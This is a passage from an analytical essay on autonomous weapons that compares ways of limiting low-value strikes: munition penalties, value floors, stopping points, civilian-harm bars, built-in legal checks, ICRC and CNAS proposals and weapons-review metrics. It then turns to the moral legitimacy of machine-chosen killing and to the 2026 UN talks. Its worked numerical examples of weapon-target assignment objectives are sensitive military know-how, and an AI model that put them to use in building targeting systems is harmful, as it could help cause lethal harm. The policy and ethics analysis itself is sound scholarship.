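The simplest change is to subtract a penalty for each munition fired, so that the machine fires only when a strike adds more expected value than the penalty removes. With a penalty of 2 per munition, the best plan in the earlier ten-munition example uses only five: three on the launcher (worth 100) and two on the armoured vehicle (worth 20). It keeps 115.5 of the original 121 units of expected value, about 95%, and does not attack the truck (worth 2).

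This works only if the target values are roughly right. In the next table the true values stay the same, but the machine receives values that are wrong by a factor of ten. The last column subtracts 2 for each munition fired.

| Values the machine receives | Munitions fired | At launcher, armoured vehicle, truck | True expected value | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 5 | 3, 2, 0 | 115.5 | 105.5 |
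| Truck ten times too high | 7 | 3, 2, 2 | 117.3 | 103.3 |
| All ten times too high | 10 | 5, 3, 2 | 121.0 | 101.0 |
| All ten times too low | 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 91.0 | 87.0 |

If every value is ten times too high, the cost has no effect and the machine fires everything it has, whereas values ten times too low make it ignore the armoured vehicle. Setting the values too low is the worse mistake for the commander, so planners have a reason to err on the high side. But the table leaves out harm to anyone near the truck, which grows when the values are too high.

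Subtracting the cost of munitions also fails to screen out low-value attacks in models that forbid holding fire, such as the interceptor model in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025). If all ten munitions have to fly, every plan costs 20, so subtracting the cost does not change which plan ranks highest. Similarly, a one-way drone cannot land again, so once it is in the air it is lost whether or not it strikes, and its price is no longer a reason to hold fire.

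Planners can instead limit total spending. Norkin describes solving the problem repeatedly with different budgets, which shows how much value each extra munition adds and lets a person choose where to stop. A budget of 10 gives the same five-munition plan as a price of 2. But if the truck is the only target that day, a price of 2 prevents any launch, while a budget of 10 lets the machine fire five munitions at the truck.

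### A minimum value for each strike

A value floor forbids any strike that adds less than a set amount of value. A floor of 2 produces the same five-munition plan as a munition price of 2, but the floor does not fall when munitions get cheaper, and it still applies to a drone that cannot land.

The floor has to apply to the value that the next strike adds. If it applies to the target's total value instead, and the machine may attack only targets worth at least 5, the machine does not attack the truck but still fires all ten munitions, six at the launcher and four at the armoured vehicle. The last munition adds a value of only 0.17.

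Capping the number of munitions per target has the opposite weakness. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) includes such a cap to avoid sending too many weapons at one target. With a cap of two, the machine in the example fires six munitions, two at each target, for 111 units of value. It uses one more munition than under the floor but achieves less value, because two go to the truck and the launcher has a 9% chance of surviving instead of 2.7%.

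A floor can also block strikes that matter only together. In the earlier case of five radars covering a bomber route, destroying one radar was worth 2 by itself and 92 as part of the full plan. With a floor of 10, software that counted only the first strike's own value would block the whole attack. If the machine's score is a proxy for military value, a strike on a wreck that earns full points would still pass the floor.

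### A stopping point

Even with a price or a floor, the machine attacks the armoured vehicle after the launcher is destroyed, whether or not the operation requires that attack. A stopping point ends the attack once the force has achieved its aim. In the valley example, the commander wanted a 95% chance of destroying the launcher so that helicopters could fly.

Norkin's formulas can include a minimum probability for each target, but a machine that must reach 95% and also maximise value will carry on past 95%. The designer has to turn the problem round and ask for the fewest munitions that reach the required probability. Each munition leaves the launcher a 0.3 chance of surviving, so the number of munitions x must satisfy:

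0.3^x ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives x ≥ 2.49, so the machine fires three and stops.

This change to the objective function deals with marginal value most directly, because it assigns no value to further attacks once the force has achieved its aim. It doesn't help when the aim has no end point, such as wearing the enemy down. It also fails if the weapon can't detect that the force has achieved the aim. For example, a drone without a radio link will keep looking for the launcher even if the helicopters take another route. A weapon may also stop too soon if it hits a decoy and records a success.

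### Civilian harm as a bar or a penalty

Designers can account for civilian harm with a fixed bar, which blocks any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians, or with a penalty subtracted from the strike's value. The table applies both to three invented strikes, with a bar of 0.1 expected deaths and a penalty of 20 units per expected death.

| Strike | Value added | Expected deaths | With the bar | With the penalty |
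|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 70 | 3 | Blocked | Allowed (70 − 60 = 10) |
| Armoured vehicle | 14 | 0.05 | Allowed | Allowed (14 − 1 = 13) |
| Truck | 1.4 | 0.09 | Allowed | Blocked (1.4 − 1.8 = −0.4) |

The bar blocks a strike that would destroy a launcher but kill three people, yet it allows one that risks a life for almost no military gain. The penalty allows the launcher strike and blocks the other. It also requires each strike's value to outweigh its own expected deaths, so two valuable strikes can no longer make up for three poor ones, as they did in the earlier example of five strikes.

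But unlike the bar, the penalty depends on the target values. If the machine assigns the truck a value of 20, the first strike on it appears to add 14 units, enough to outweigh 0.7 expected deaths. At the truck's true value, the strike would outweigh only 0.07. A designer worried about both problems can use the bar and the penalty together, though the user still has to judge whether the remaining harm is excessive.

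*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a concept for a weapon that would itself calculate how much weight to give proportionality. The weapon would simulate situations with different levels of proportionality and of force protection, which approximates military advantage, and then decide whether to fire. The concept assumes that the weapon can already score both reliably, which is the hardest part of the problem.

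### A design with legal checks built in

A more ambitious proposal puts the legal tests in separate software that people can inspect. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers presented it in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, at the 2022 COINE workshop on norms and ethics for software agents. Their design follows the order in which commanders apply the law: distinction when they analyse targets, proportionality and harm minimisation when they choose weapons, and repeated checks until the moment of firing.

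The software would work in five steps:

1. It lists the available options, each combining a target, a weapon and a method of attack.
2. It predicts the possible results of each option and their probabilities.
3. It scores those results for military advantage and civilian harm.
4. It tests every option against the law and the commander's goals.
5. It ranks the options that pass every test by military advantage.

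The test against the commander's goals sets a value floor, since an option must achieve a minimum level of whatever the commander wants. A follow-up paper, *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), suggests separate minimums for components of military advantage, such as ground gained or disruption of enemy activity.

The proportionality test divides expected civilian harm by expected military advantage and rejects any option whose ratio exceeds a fixed limit. This screens out low-value strikes near civilians, because the ratio rises as the advantage shrinks. With no civilians nearby, the ratio is zero no matter how trivial the strike is, and the designers would let the weapon skip the test. Only the floor then prevents the weapon from attacking a worthless target.

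The harm-minimising test, as written in the 2022 formula, selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose a strike on the launcher has an advantage of 70 and 0.1 expected deaths, while a strike on a truck in an empty field has an advantage of 1.4 and no expected deaths. The truck has the lower ratio, so the launcher fails the test. If the commander's floor then rules out the truck, no option passes every test and the weapon does nothing. The formula makes sense for comparing two weapons against the same target, but the design also uses it to compare different targets. Applying the floor first would solve this case, and the 2023 paper refines the tests.

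The design depends on the scores. Kwik and his co-authors propose that people label possible results with numbers and that a machine-learning model learn from these labels to score new results. Labellers who saw only "truck destroyed" would give it the same number before and after the loss of the launcher, so they would also need to know the state of the operation. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that equally reasonable commanders may disagree about a label.

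The 2022 paper reports no test of the system. It says the model still needs verification and sketches statistical tests for the parts that recognise objects and predict results, and formal and legal checks for the rest. The 2023 paper still describes a hypothetical system and does not work through a targeting scenario. Armed forces may be building something similar in secret, but that would not show that this design works.

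### The ICRC's proposed limits

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot understand and predict, and to restrict the rest. These limits don't require a machine to calculate military advantage.

| Proposed limit | Low-value strikes it prevents | Low-value strikes it allows |
|---|---|---|
| No targeting of people | Strikes on soldiers retreating on foot | Strikes on the same soldiers in an armoured carrier |
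| Only objects that are military by nature | Strikes on petrol stations and borrowed lorries | A strike on a tank without fuel, far from the fighting |
| Limited area and duration | Strikes outside the area or after the deadline | Any within them |
| Limited number of strikes | All those after the last permitted strike | Those on worthless targets that the weapon meets first |
| Only where no civilians are present | Those that endanger civilians | Those that endanger only soldiers |
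| Supervision and deactivation | Those a supervisor recognises and stops in time | Those that happen too fast or after the link fails |

Most of these limits work by reducing the number of possible strikes. If matching targets turn up at random, halving both the area and the duration cuts the expected number of strikes to a quarter, but the proportion that are worthless stays the same. A limit of five strikes produces the good five-munition plan if the weapon ranks its targets by value. If it attacks the first matching vehicles it finds, and four in five of those are trucks, it will use about four of its five strikes on trucks.

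A short duration also gives the target values less time to go out of date. Suppose there is a 10% chance each hour that some event makes a strike pointless. A strike one hour after activation then has a 90% chance of still mattering, but after twelve hours the chance is 28%.

The ICRC also proposes one rule that directly concerns marginal value. A weapon that its user cannot monitor and deactivate must have a way to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it when it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched". This stopping point raises the same difficulty of how the weapon would detect that its purpose has ended. The user could set a timer, but it would not account for later events. If the helicopters cross the valley at dawn, the user can set the weapon to switch off then, but if another unit destroys the launcher at midnight, the weapon will stay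 active for several hours too long.

A supervisor can also stop strikes that would add little military value, if they know how the operation is going and ask whether the next strike still matters. A supervisor who checks only that the object on the screen is a tank repeats a check the weapon has already made using its target profile.

### The CNAS principles and renewed approval

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, set out seven principles for the Center for a New American Security in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Under these principles, a responsible chain of command sets the weapon's objectives and limits, and only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill. Users must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. Once a person has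 started the sequence, the weapon may complete it without further supervision, within set limits on place and time.

The principles address low-value strikes mainly by requiring every use of a weapon to meet mission objectives. They also require commanders to act on evidence that a weapon is behaving contrary to expectations, the law or their orders. This second requirement is less help against low-value strikes, because a weapon that destroys a worthless truck may be behaving as expected.

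Work argues that requiring supervision of every strike would be impractical. The CBU-105, an American air-dropped weapon, releases 40 small munitions called skeets, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle within seconds. Approving all of these attacks would take 40 operators, and Work fears that such a rule would push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more harm.

The Pentagon classes weapons like the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person selects the group of vehicles, while the ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions of this kind as autonomous weapons. A limit on autonomous weapons would therefore cover these weapons under the ICRC's definition but not under the Pentagon's. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, identifies the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap.

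Renewed approval is less demanding than constant supervision. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy required weapons to finish an attack within the time the commander intended, and otherwise to end it or ask an operator before continuing. CNAS links this rule to LOCAAS, a small American weapon built to hunt for missile launchers over 62 square miles, or a larger area if the targets were closer. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders worried about unintended attacks as the search area or duration grew. A data link would have let the weapon ask for instructions, but it would also have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

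That rule uses time as its trigger. A rule against low-value strikes could use other triggers, such as the destruction of the main target, a change in the mission or the next strike being worth less than the floor. In the ten-munition example, a weapon that checked its results could attack the launcher and the armoured vehicle without asking, then request approval for the truck.

American policy may soon change. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 2012 directive aimed mainly to prevent failures that lead to unintended attacks. A strike on a tank that matches the target profile but no longer has military value is not such a failure, so a rule written only for failures would not prevent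 it.

Involving a person does not guarantee a good decision. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated a planner and a decision-support system assessing proportionality together. The pair reached a lawful balance at first, but under high uncertainty the military advantage became negative while expected civilian harm stayed elevated, despite a cap on harm linked to the system's autonomy. The result partly reflects the model's design, which ties military advantage to the authority that people delegate, but it illustrates how a cap on harm can still allow a strike that no longer has any military advantage.

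### What a weapons review would have to measure

States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review each new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says that reviewers must be able to predict how an autonomous weapon will behave, and that a state must repeat the review if machine learning or any other change affects how the weapon selects targets. But commanders may assign new values to targets for every mission, so the values that determine whether the weapon attacks a truck may not exist at the time of the review.

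To find low-value strikes, reviewers would have to compare the weapon's behaviour with the mission aim instead of its own score. In a simulation, the people who write the scenario can fix what each strike really adds at each moment without telling the weapon. Reviewers could then measure:

- the share of strikes that add less than the floor, and the civilian harm those strikes cause;
- the number of strikes after the force has achieved its aim;
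- the change in the number of strikes when the stock grows from ten munitions to a hundred but the targets stay the same;
- the effect of target values that are ten times too high or too low;
- the difference between two otherwise identical missions when another unit has already destroyed the launcher in one of them, both with and without a working radio link.

Reviewers need many trials to show that a mistake is rare. For example, they would need about 300 simulated missions without a pointless strike to be 95% confident that fewer than one mission in a hundred includes one. The result would hold only for missions like those they simulated.

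Tests of legal knowledge cannot replace these measurements. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military settings, includes a question about an attack that is likely to cause 15 civilian casualties and that, according to intelligence estimates, offers a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer states the proportionality rule. A model can choose it without working out what the attack would achieve, because the question gives the estimate.

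A reviewer who found many low-value strikes might still have no legal reason to reject the weapon. The law, as usually read, sets no minimum gain for killing enemy soldiers, so the armed forces would need their own policy for rejecting it. Reviewers may also have little time. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memo saying that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough for a gun that shoots down drones over a base. For a weapon that searches for ground targets, computers could run 300 missions quickly, but people would first have to write the scenarios and decide what each strike was worth.

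### Speed and escaping targets

Commanders have a serious objection to floors and pauses. A mobile launcher can drive away while a weapon waits for approval, and a floor may spare a truck that turns out to be militarily important. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

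The objection from speed applies to pauses much more than to floors, because software can compare a strike's value with a floor almost instantly. The value lost to a pause depends on the target. Suppose that half of all targets escape while the weapon waits. A pause before the first strike on the launcher loses 35 of the 70 units the strike would have added, but a pause before the first strike on the truck loses only 0.7. A user who requires approval only for strikes below the floor therefore gives up very little. The ICRC adds that speed does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions. The law may require an attacker to choose a slower weapon if using it is feasible and would let a person step in and reduce civilian harm.

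Saving munitions can also help the attacker later. The last five munitions in the original plan add about 5.5 units. If saved for a second launcher worth 100, they would add almost 100, so saving them is better if the chance of a second launcher appearing is more than about 6%. Saving munitions matters more when they are scarce. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the United States has lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF’s Roles*. One-way drones already in flight are an exception because they cannot be saved for later.

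An enemy can also exploit a floor. If it learns that the weapon ignores trucks, it can use trucks to move its commanders or ammunition for its rocket launchers. The attacker can keep the floor secret and revise the target values, but some important targets will still receive values that are too low. Requiring human approval for attacks below the floor handles this better than banning them, because a person may notice that the software has set a truck's value too low.

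## Whether lethal force chosen by a machine can be legitimate

The user of an autonomous weapon activates it without knowing exactly which people and vehicles it will hit, even under strict limits on place, time and number of strikes. Some of those strikes may achieve nothing. Many critics think killing this way is illegitimate, however well the weapon works.

In this debate, a "legitimate" use of force can mean one that is lawful, one that is morally justified, or one that is accepted by the people in whose name an army fights. A single killing can be legitimate in one sense and not in another. Shooting the twelve soldiers retreating through the forest would probably be lawful, but it would be hard to justify morally if the war were about to end, and it might still be popular at home. A weapon's record of obeying the law therefore shows only that its attacks are lawful, not that they are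 morally justified or accepted by the public.

### The argument from answerable judgement

The main moral argument against autonomous weapons runs as follows:

1. Killing in war is legitimate only if someone answerable for it has judged it to be worth its cost.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which strikes it will make.
3. So nobody has judged whether each resulting killing is worth its cost.
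4. Those killings are therefore not legitimate.

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, held a strong version of the first premise. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) quotes him as writing that each time "a human being should decide afresh whether to cross that threshold". Otherwise, he thought, killing becomes a mechanical process. This objection would apply even to a machine more accurate than any soldier.

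An officer can think for an hour and still order a pointless killing, so deliberation does not make a killing right. The premise that someone must judge whether to kill is more plausible as a claim about what soldiers owe to the people they kill. A life matters too much to take without anyone considering whether there is enough reason. On that view, a straggler killed without such consideration is wronged even if his death happens to shorten the war.

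If every killing needed fresh deliberation to be legitimate, most fighting would be illegitimate. A soldier who fires at a movement in a trench has half a second and may judge only that the target is an enemy. But the soldier also has orders, training and a rough idea of why the trench matters, and a superior can later ask about all of them. A more defensible premise is that someone accountable must have judged strikes of this kind, in these circumstances, to be worth the harm they cause. Under this premise, much ordinary warfare can be legitimate, but a strike that a weapon makes after the circumstances have changed is not.

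The second premise is truer of some weapons than of others. The crew of a warship with automatic guns does not approve each shot but knows that the targets will be incoming missiles. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, considers the risks in that case relatively limited, according to Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. He worries more about loitering weapons that search for radars, because a radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use.

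### Approving strikes in advance

An obvious reply is that the user judges the strikes before they happen. Heller holds that autonomous weapons decide nothing, because they only carry out targeting rules that people gave them, and that the people who chose the kinds of target made the decision to kill. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, likewise expected these weapons to attack only targets that met preset criteria, within an area that people had chosen.

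Whether that advance decision amounts to a judgement about each strike depends on what the user knew. Suppose ten enemy armoured vehicles are heading for a bridge. Destroying each of the first four adds 25 units of military value because it holds up the crossing. Destroying each later one adds only 1 because the column has already turned back. Every strike has a 10% chance of killing a civilian, and the strict commander from earlier examples would count that risk as 2 units of harm.

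A user who limits the weapon to four strikes has judged all of them worthwhile, without knowing which vehicles it will hit. A user who allows ten can point to a good total, 106 units of value for a cost of 20, but six of the strikes have a cost greater than their value. Advance approval can therefore meet the weaker premise, provided the user's reason for approving the strikes still applies when the weapon makes them. That reason doesn't depend on which vehicle comes first, but it no longer applies if the column has turned back without the user's knowledge.

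Advance approval also means less if the machine itself calculates the value of its targets. In *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014), the political theorist Heather Roff argued that a machine which picks targets by their value is doing strategy. If a weapon did this instead of analysts and commanders, the user would be approving a method of valuing targets, and might be unable to explain why the weapon chose a depot over a bridge.

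Heller could answer that people wrote the method too, but they wrote it without knowing about this operation, and the account of programming that Heller quotes accepts that perhaps nobody foresaw what the machine would do. Advance approval is a good reply for a weapon with a narrow task and a short life, but a poor one for a weapon told to find and destroy whatever matters most.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), called on states to ensure that such a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. That would stop the weapon from rewriting its instructions, but a user could still give it very broad ones.

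### Bombs, artillery and mines

Soldiers have long used weapons without knowing whom they would kill. Wood, who argued in 2020 against robots designed to kill, uses this fact to defend autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). Wood points out that the rule of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, and that what the law expects of them depends on the information they have. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and see who has dropped a rifle. A helicopter crew or a distant artillery crew usually cannot, and the law does not require them to recognise every wounded enemy.

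The legal standard here is called the Rendulic Rule, after a German general whom an American tribunal tried at Nuremberg. In 1944 Lothar Rendulic's troops laid waste to northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit, which never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have believed, on the information he had, that the destruction was necessary. Destruction with almost no military value may therefore be lawful if a commander made an honest judgement about it. This makes the judgement more important, so the user of an autonomous weapon would need to be able to say, as Rendulic could, what they had expected the destruction to achieve.

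Wood's comparison is strong on the question it addresses. A weapon that hunts tanks is not unlawful everywhere just because it might mistake a bulldozer for one. It may be lawful in a desert, or even near a building site if destroying the tanks is important enough and no more discriminating weapon is available. Schmitt likewise distinguishes an unlawful weapon from the unlawful use of a lawful one. A rifle, for example, remains lawful even though someone can use it to murder a civilian.

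But recognising a tank does not establish that destroying it has any military value. Wood describes distinction in wars between regular armies as largely a matter of object recognition, so the comparison with artillery supports a claim about lawful targets, not about military value. The timing also differs, because an artillery crew fires at a place that somebody has just chosen and the shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a loitering weapon may strike hours after the user's last judgement about the operation.

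Mines are closer to autonomous weapons in this respect, since a mine can kill long after the battle it was laid for. They offer a precedent to both sides, because armies have used them for generations but most states have joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that some European states have recently left that treaty because of the threat from Russia. Their withdrawal weakens the precedent for a ban.

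In 2013 Schmitt called a ban premature because no such weapons had got past the design stage, which is no longer a reason to wait. Schmitt also dismissed fears that robots would "go rogue". The weapon in the bridge example would not have to go rogue, because it would be following its instructions when it destroyed the tenth vehicle.

### Human judgement in battle

The argument from answerable judgement would be much weaker if human judgement were usually bad. Heller thinks critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is never overcome by anger. Decades of psychological research show that real people are biased, tired and frightened, particularly in combat. Heller expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers do, given how fast sensors and AI are improving.

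The roboticist Ronald Arkin had made a related claim in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), arguing that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, and that it will not take revenge for a dead friend. Human approval can also be a formality. If the reports about Lavender are right, officers made the final decision on each target but hardly exercised the judgement that critics of autonomous weapons want to preserve.

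Arkin's claim, however, is about what engineers could build. A machine without fear can wait before firing, but it will wait only if instructed to. Because drones feel neither fear nor fatigue, they can also search a forest for stragglers whom tired soldiers would have left alone.

Heller also argues that compassion is irrelevant to whether soldiers obey the law, and that anger and stress do more harm in battle than compassion does good. That may be true of unlawful killing. But when the law permits a killing that serves little purpose, a soldier's reluctance is one of the few things that might prevent it. If compassion has little to do with obeying the law, a machine's legal compliance does little to make up for its lack of compassion.

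Comparing average performance also hides a difference in how errors are distributed. Suppose 100 officers each face one decision and each has an independent 10% chance of ordering a pointless strike. They will order about ten such strikes on average, with less than one chance in a thousand of more than 20. Now suppose 100 weapons share the same software, and there is a 5% chance that an error in its target values makes each of them carry out one pointless strike. The average falls to five, but the chance of more than 20 rises to 5%. Shared software does have the advantage that engineers can correct an error everywhere at once, if someone notices it. Nobody has published the figures needed to make this comparison for real weapons.

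Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz dispute the idea that unemotional killing is morally better. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), they place autonomous weapons in a history of systematic killing, in which an orderly process encouraged people to treat victims as objects and weakened the killers' moral agency. They think autonomous weapons repeat these problems and may intensify them. On their account, efficient killing without hatred may be worse because nothing in the process prompts anyone to stop.

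Heller argues that objections of this general kind romanticise war, since most killing stopped being face to face long ago. That is a fair point, and much of what Renic and Schwarz fear could happen with a decision-support system and a person clicking "approve". Their argument is therefore better as a warning about high-volume targeting than as a reason to single out autonomous weapons. It applies well to attacks of little military value, because these are most likely when nobody involved has to think about the next attack.

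### Who answers for a lawful but pointless killing

Discussions of accountability usually concern war crimes. Heller argues that the "accountability gap" for autonomous weapons is much exaggerated, and that replacing a soldier with a machine makes no significant difference to criminal responsibility. But UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC President Spoljaric said in a joint appeal of August 2026 that they feared responsibility for errors and breaches of the rules would become harder to establish.

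If a weapon kills a retreating soldier for no military gain, there may be no crime for anyone to be responsible for. The rolling text declares that responsibility cannot pass to machines and requires states to investigate incidents "that may involve violations of IHL" (international humanitarian law). A lawful killing that brought no military gain would not clearly trigger an investigation.

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys an ammunition truck and kills its two drivers, who are soldiers, several hours after another unit destroyed the launcher that the truck supplied. No civilians are nearby. Somebody could have prevented the strike, and who should answer for it depends on why it happened.

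| Why the weapon struck | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The user knew that the launcher was gone but left the weapon running | The user |
| Nobody could reach the weapon by radio | Whoever approved a long mission without a link |
| The truck's value was ten times too high | The planners who set it |
| The software could not register that the launcher was gone | The designers, and the reviewers who accepted it |

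The user is the natural person to answer for the attack first, because the user activated the weapon and was responsible for knowing its limits. But a user who received a bad table of target values and a weapon with no radio link may have acted reasonably. Each of the other people involved contributed something and can blame somebody else. This problem also arises without autonomy, as when a large headquarters plans an air strike, but autonomy removes the pilot, who in a conventional attack has a last chance to ask what the strike is for.

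Armed forces can deal with this without creating a new crime. They already hold officers accountable for wasted munitions and failed operations that broke no law. If users had to record, before activating the weapon, what the strikes were meant to achieve and what would make them pointless, a superior could compare the record with what the weapon did. To write the record, users would also have to make the judgement that the moral argument requires, and a user who could write only "destroy enemy vehicles" would not have made it.

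Public acceptance is a weaker check on such killings. Citizens seldom hear about a strike on two enemy drivers, and none of their own people die in it. Armies also keep target values and orders secret, so even an interested public could rarely tell which strikes had been pointless.

### Cheap force and the decision to go to war

The low cost to the attacker may also affect whether states go to war. Just war theory has separate principles for that decision, including a version of proportionality that compares all the harm a war will do with the good it will achieve. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, Roff (2015) argues that a state may not plan to fight with autonomous weapons even in the clearest case of self-defence.

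Roff imagines a state that faces an unjust attack and could send only machines to meet it. At first this looks like an easy choice, because the defender would lose no soldiers. Roff's objection is that the calculation stops after the first round of fighting, while proportionality covers every later round as well:

P = Σ (benefits at time T − harms at time T)

The war is proportionate only if P is at least zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first round brings 50 units of benefit and 20 of harm, a net gain of 30. If that round also makes the enemy fight on, and the second round brings 10 units of benefit and 60 of harm, the total is −20, so the war is disproportionate. The calculation includes all foreseeable harms, but only benefits connected with the just cause, such as the defence of territory.

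Roff gives two reasons to expect serious harm later. First, people attacked by machines may feel that the other side holds their lives in contempt, and so become less willing to settle. Roff cites evidence that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia bred hostility and helped terrorist groups recruit. Willingness to settle matters because, by one count Roff cites, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in a settlement. Second, Roff expects an arms race, which would spread the weapons and make later wars easier to start. Roff accepts that a state may therefore have to put its own people at risk.

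The evidence does not support a conclusion as broad as Roff's. The drones had human pilots, and Roff calls the argument conjectural. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, replies that any great imbalance of power causes resentment, and that states must still try peaceful means first. Phillips also expects oversight to limit abuses because the states able to build such weapons are mostly large, stable democracies. Russia's use of the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia makes that expectation hard to accept.

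Phillips raises a different problem about who has the authority to start a war. That decision belongs to a political community, usually acting through its government. If a state left autonomous weapons on guard in peacetime and they began hostilities on their own, it would be unclear who had decided to go to war. Few current weapons raise this problem, because people activate them in wars that have already begun.

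Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, criticise the wider claim that autonomous weapons make war more likely and therefore fail the proportionality test. They find three faults in it:

- Nobody can reliably calculate how the length and severity of one war will affect the next.
- Both supporters and opponents confuse the precision of a weapon, which engineers can measure, with proportionality, which depends on the purposes and costs of the whole war.
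- The claim treats war as unchanging, although new weapons alter what war is and how people should judge it.

They also discuss the objection that leaders who expect fewer of their soldiers to die will stop treating war as a last resort. They answer that the duty to try other means first remains the same, whatever effect a weapon has on politicians. They conclude only that these principles are the wrong way to assess the weapons, not that the weapons are acceptable.

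The first criticism weakens Roff's argument most, because a ban that covers even the clearest defensive war needs stronger support than a guess about later rounds. But uncertainty also weakens the opposite claim, that sending machines will save lives overall. The third criticism is less convincing, since people can still ask whether more of them will die even if the character of war has changed. And a duty that formally stays the same may restrain leaders less once they lose little by breaking it. Heller rejects most objections to autonomous weapons and finds the most persuasive one to be that they make it easier to go to war, but he adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

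Roff's comparison of harms and benefits gives a reason to prevent attacks of little military value, whether or not autonomous weapons make wars more common. A strike on a beaten enemy adds to the harms, and possibly to the hatred that prolongs a war, but adds almost nothing to the benefits.

### Where states stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, urged states to begin negotiating binding rules that year. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting people autonomously.

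The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a later meeting, records states' differing views of it. The group's Dutch chair called the agreed elements of a possible instrument "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

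Guterres and Spoljaric had hoped the review conference in November would start negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed this, and around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. After talks that ran past four in the morning on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports, but left open whether it would be binding. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called this a "concrete result" (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026), while campaigners called it a delay.

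The United States and China may have reached a narrower understanding. After a meeting in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contained the agreement, so it is unclear whether activating a weapon in the morning would count as involvement in a strike it made that evening.

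The diplomatic proposals deal with military value only indirectly. The rolling text of December 2025 would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and it repeats the existing rule of proportionality. It does not require anyone to check that a further strike would still serve the operation. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for two additions to a later draft, neither of which depends on what a strike would achieve: its proposed ban on weapons that target people, and its proposed restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature.

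The ICRC's separate proposal, that a weapon nobody can monitor should deactivate once it no longer serves its purpose, comes closest to a rule about military value. The rolling text would have a person assess the legal obligations that apply to an attack and ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". It doesn't list those considerations, so a state could propose that they include whether the next strike is still worth making.
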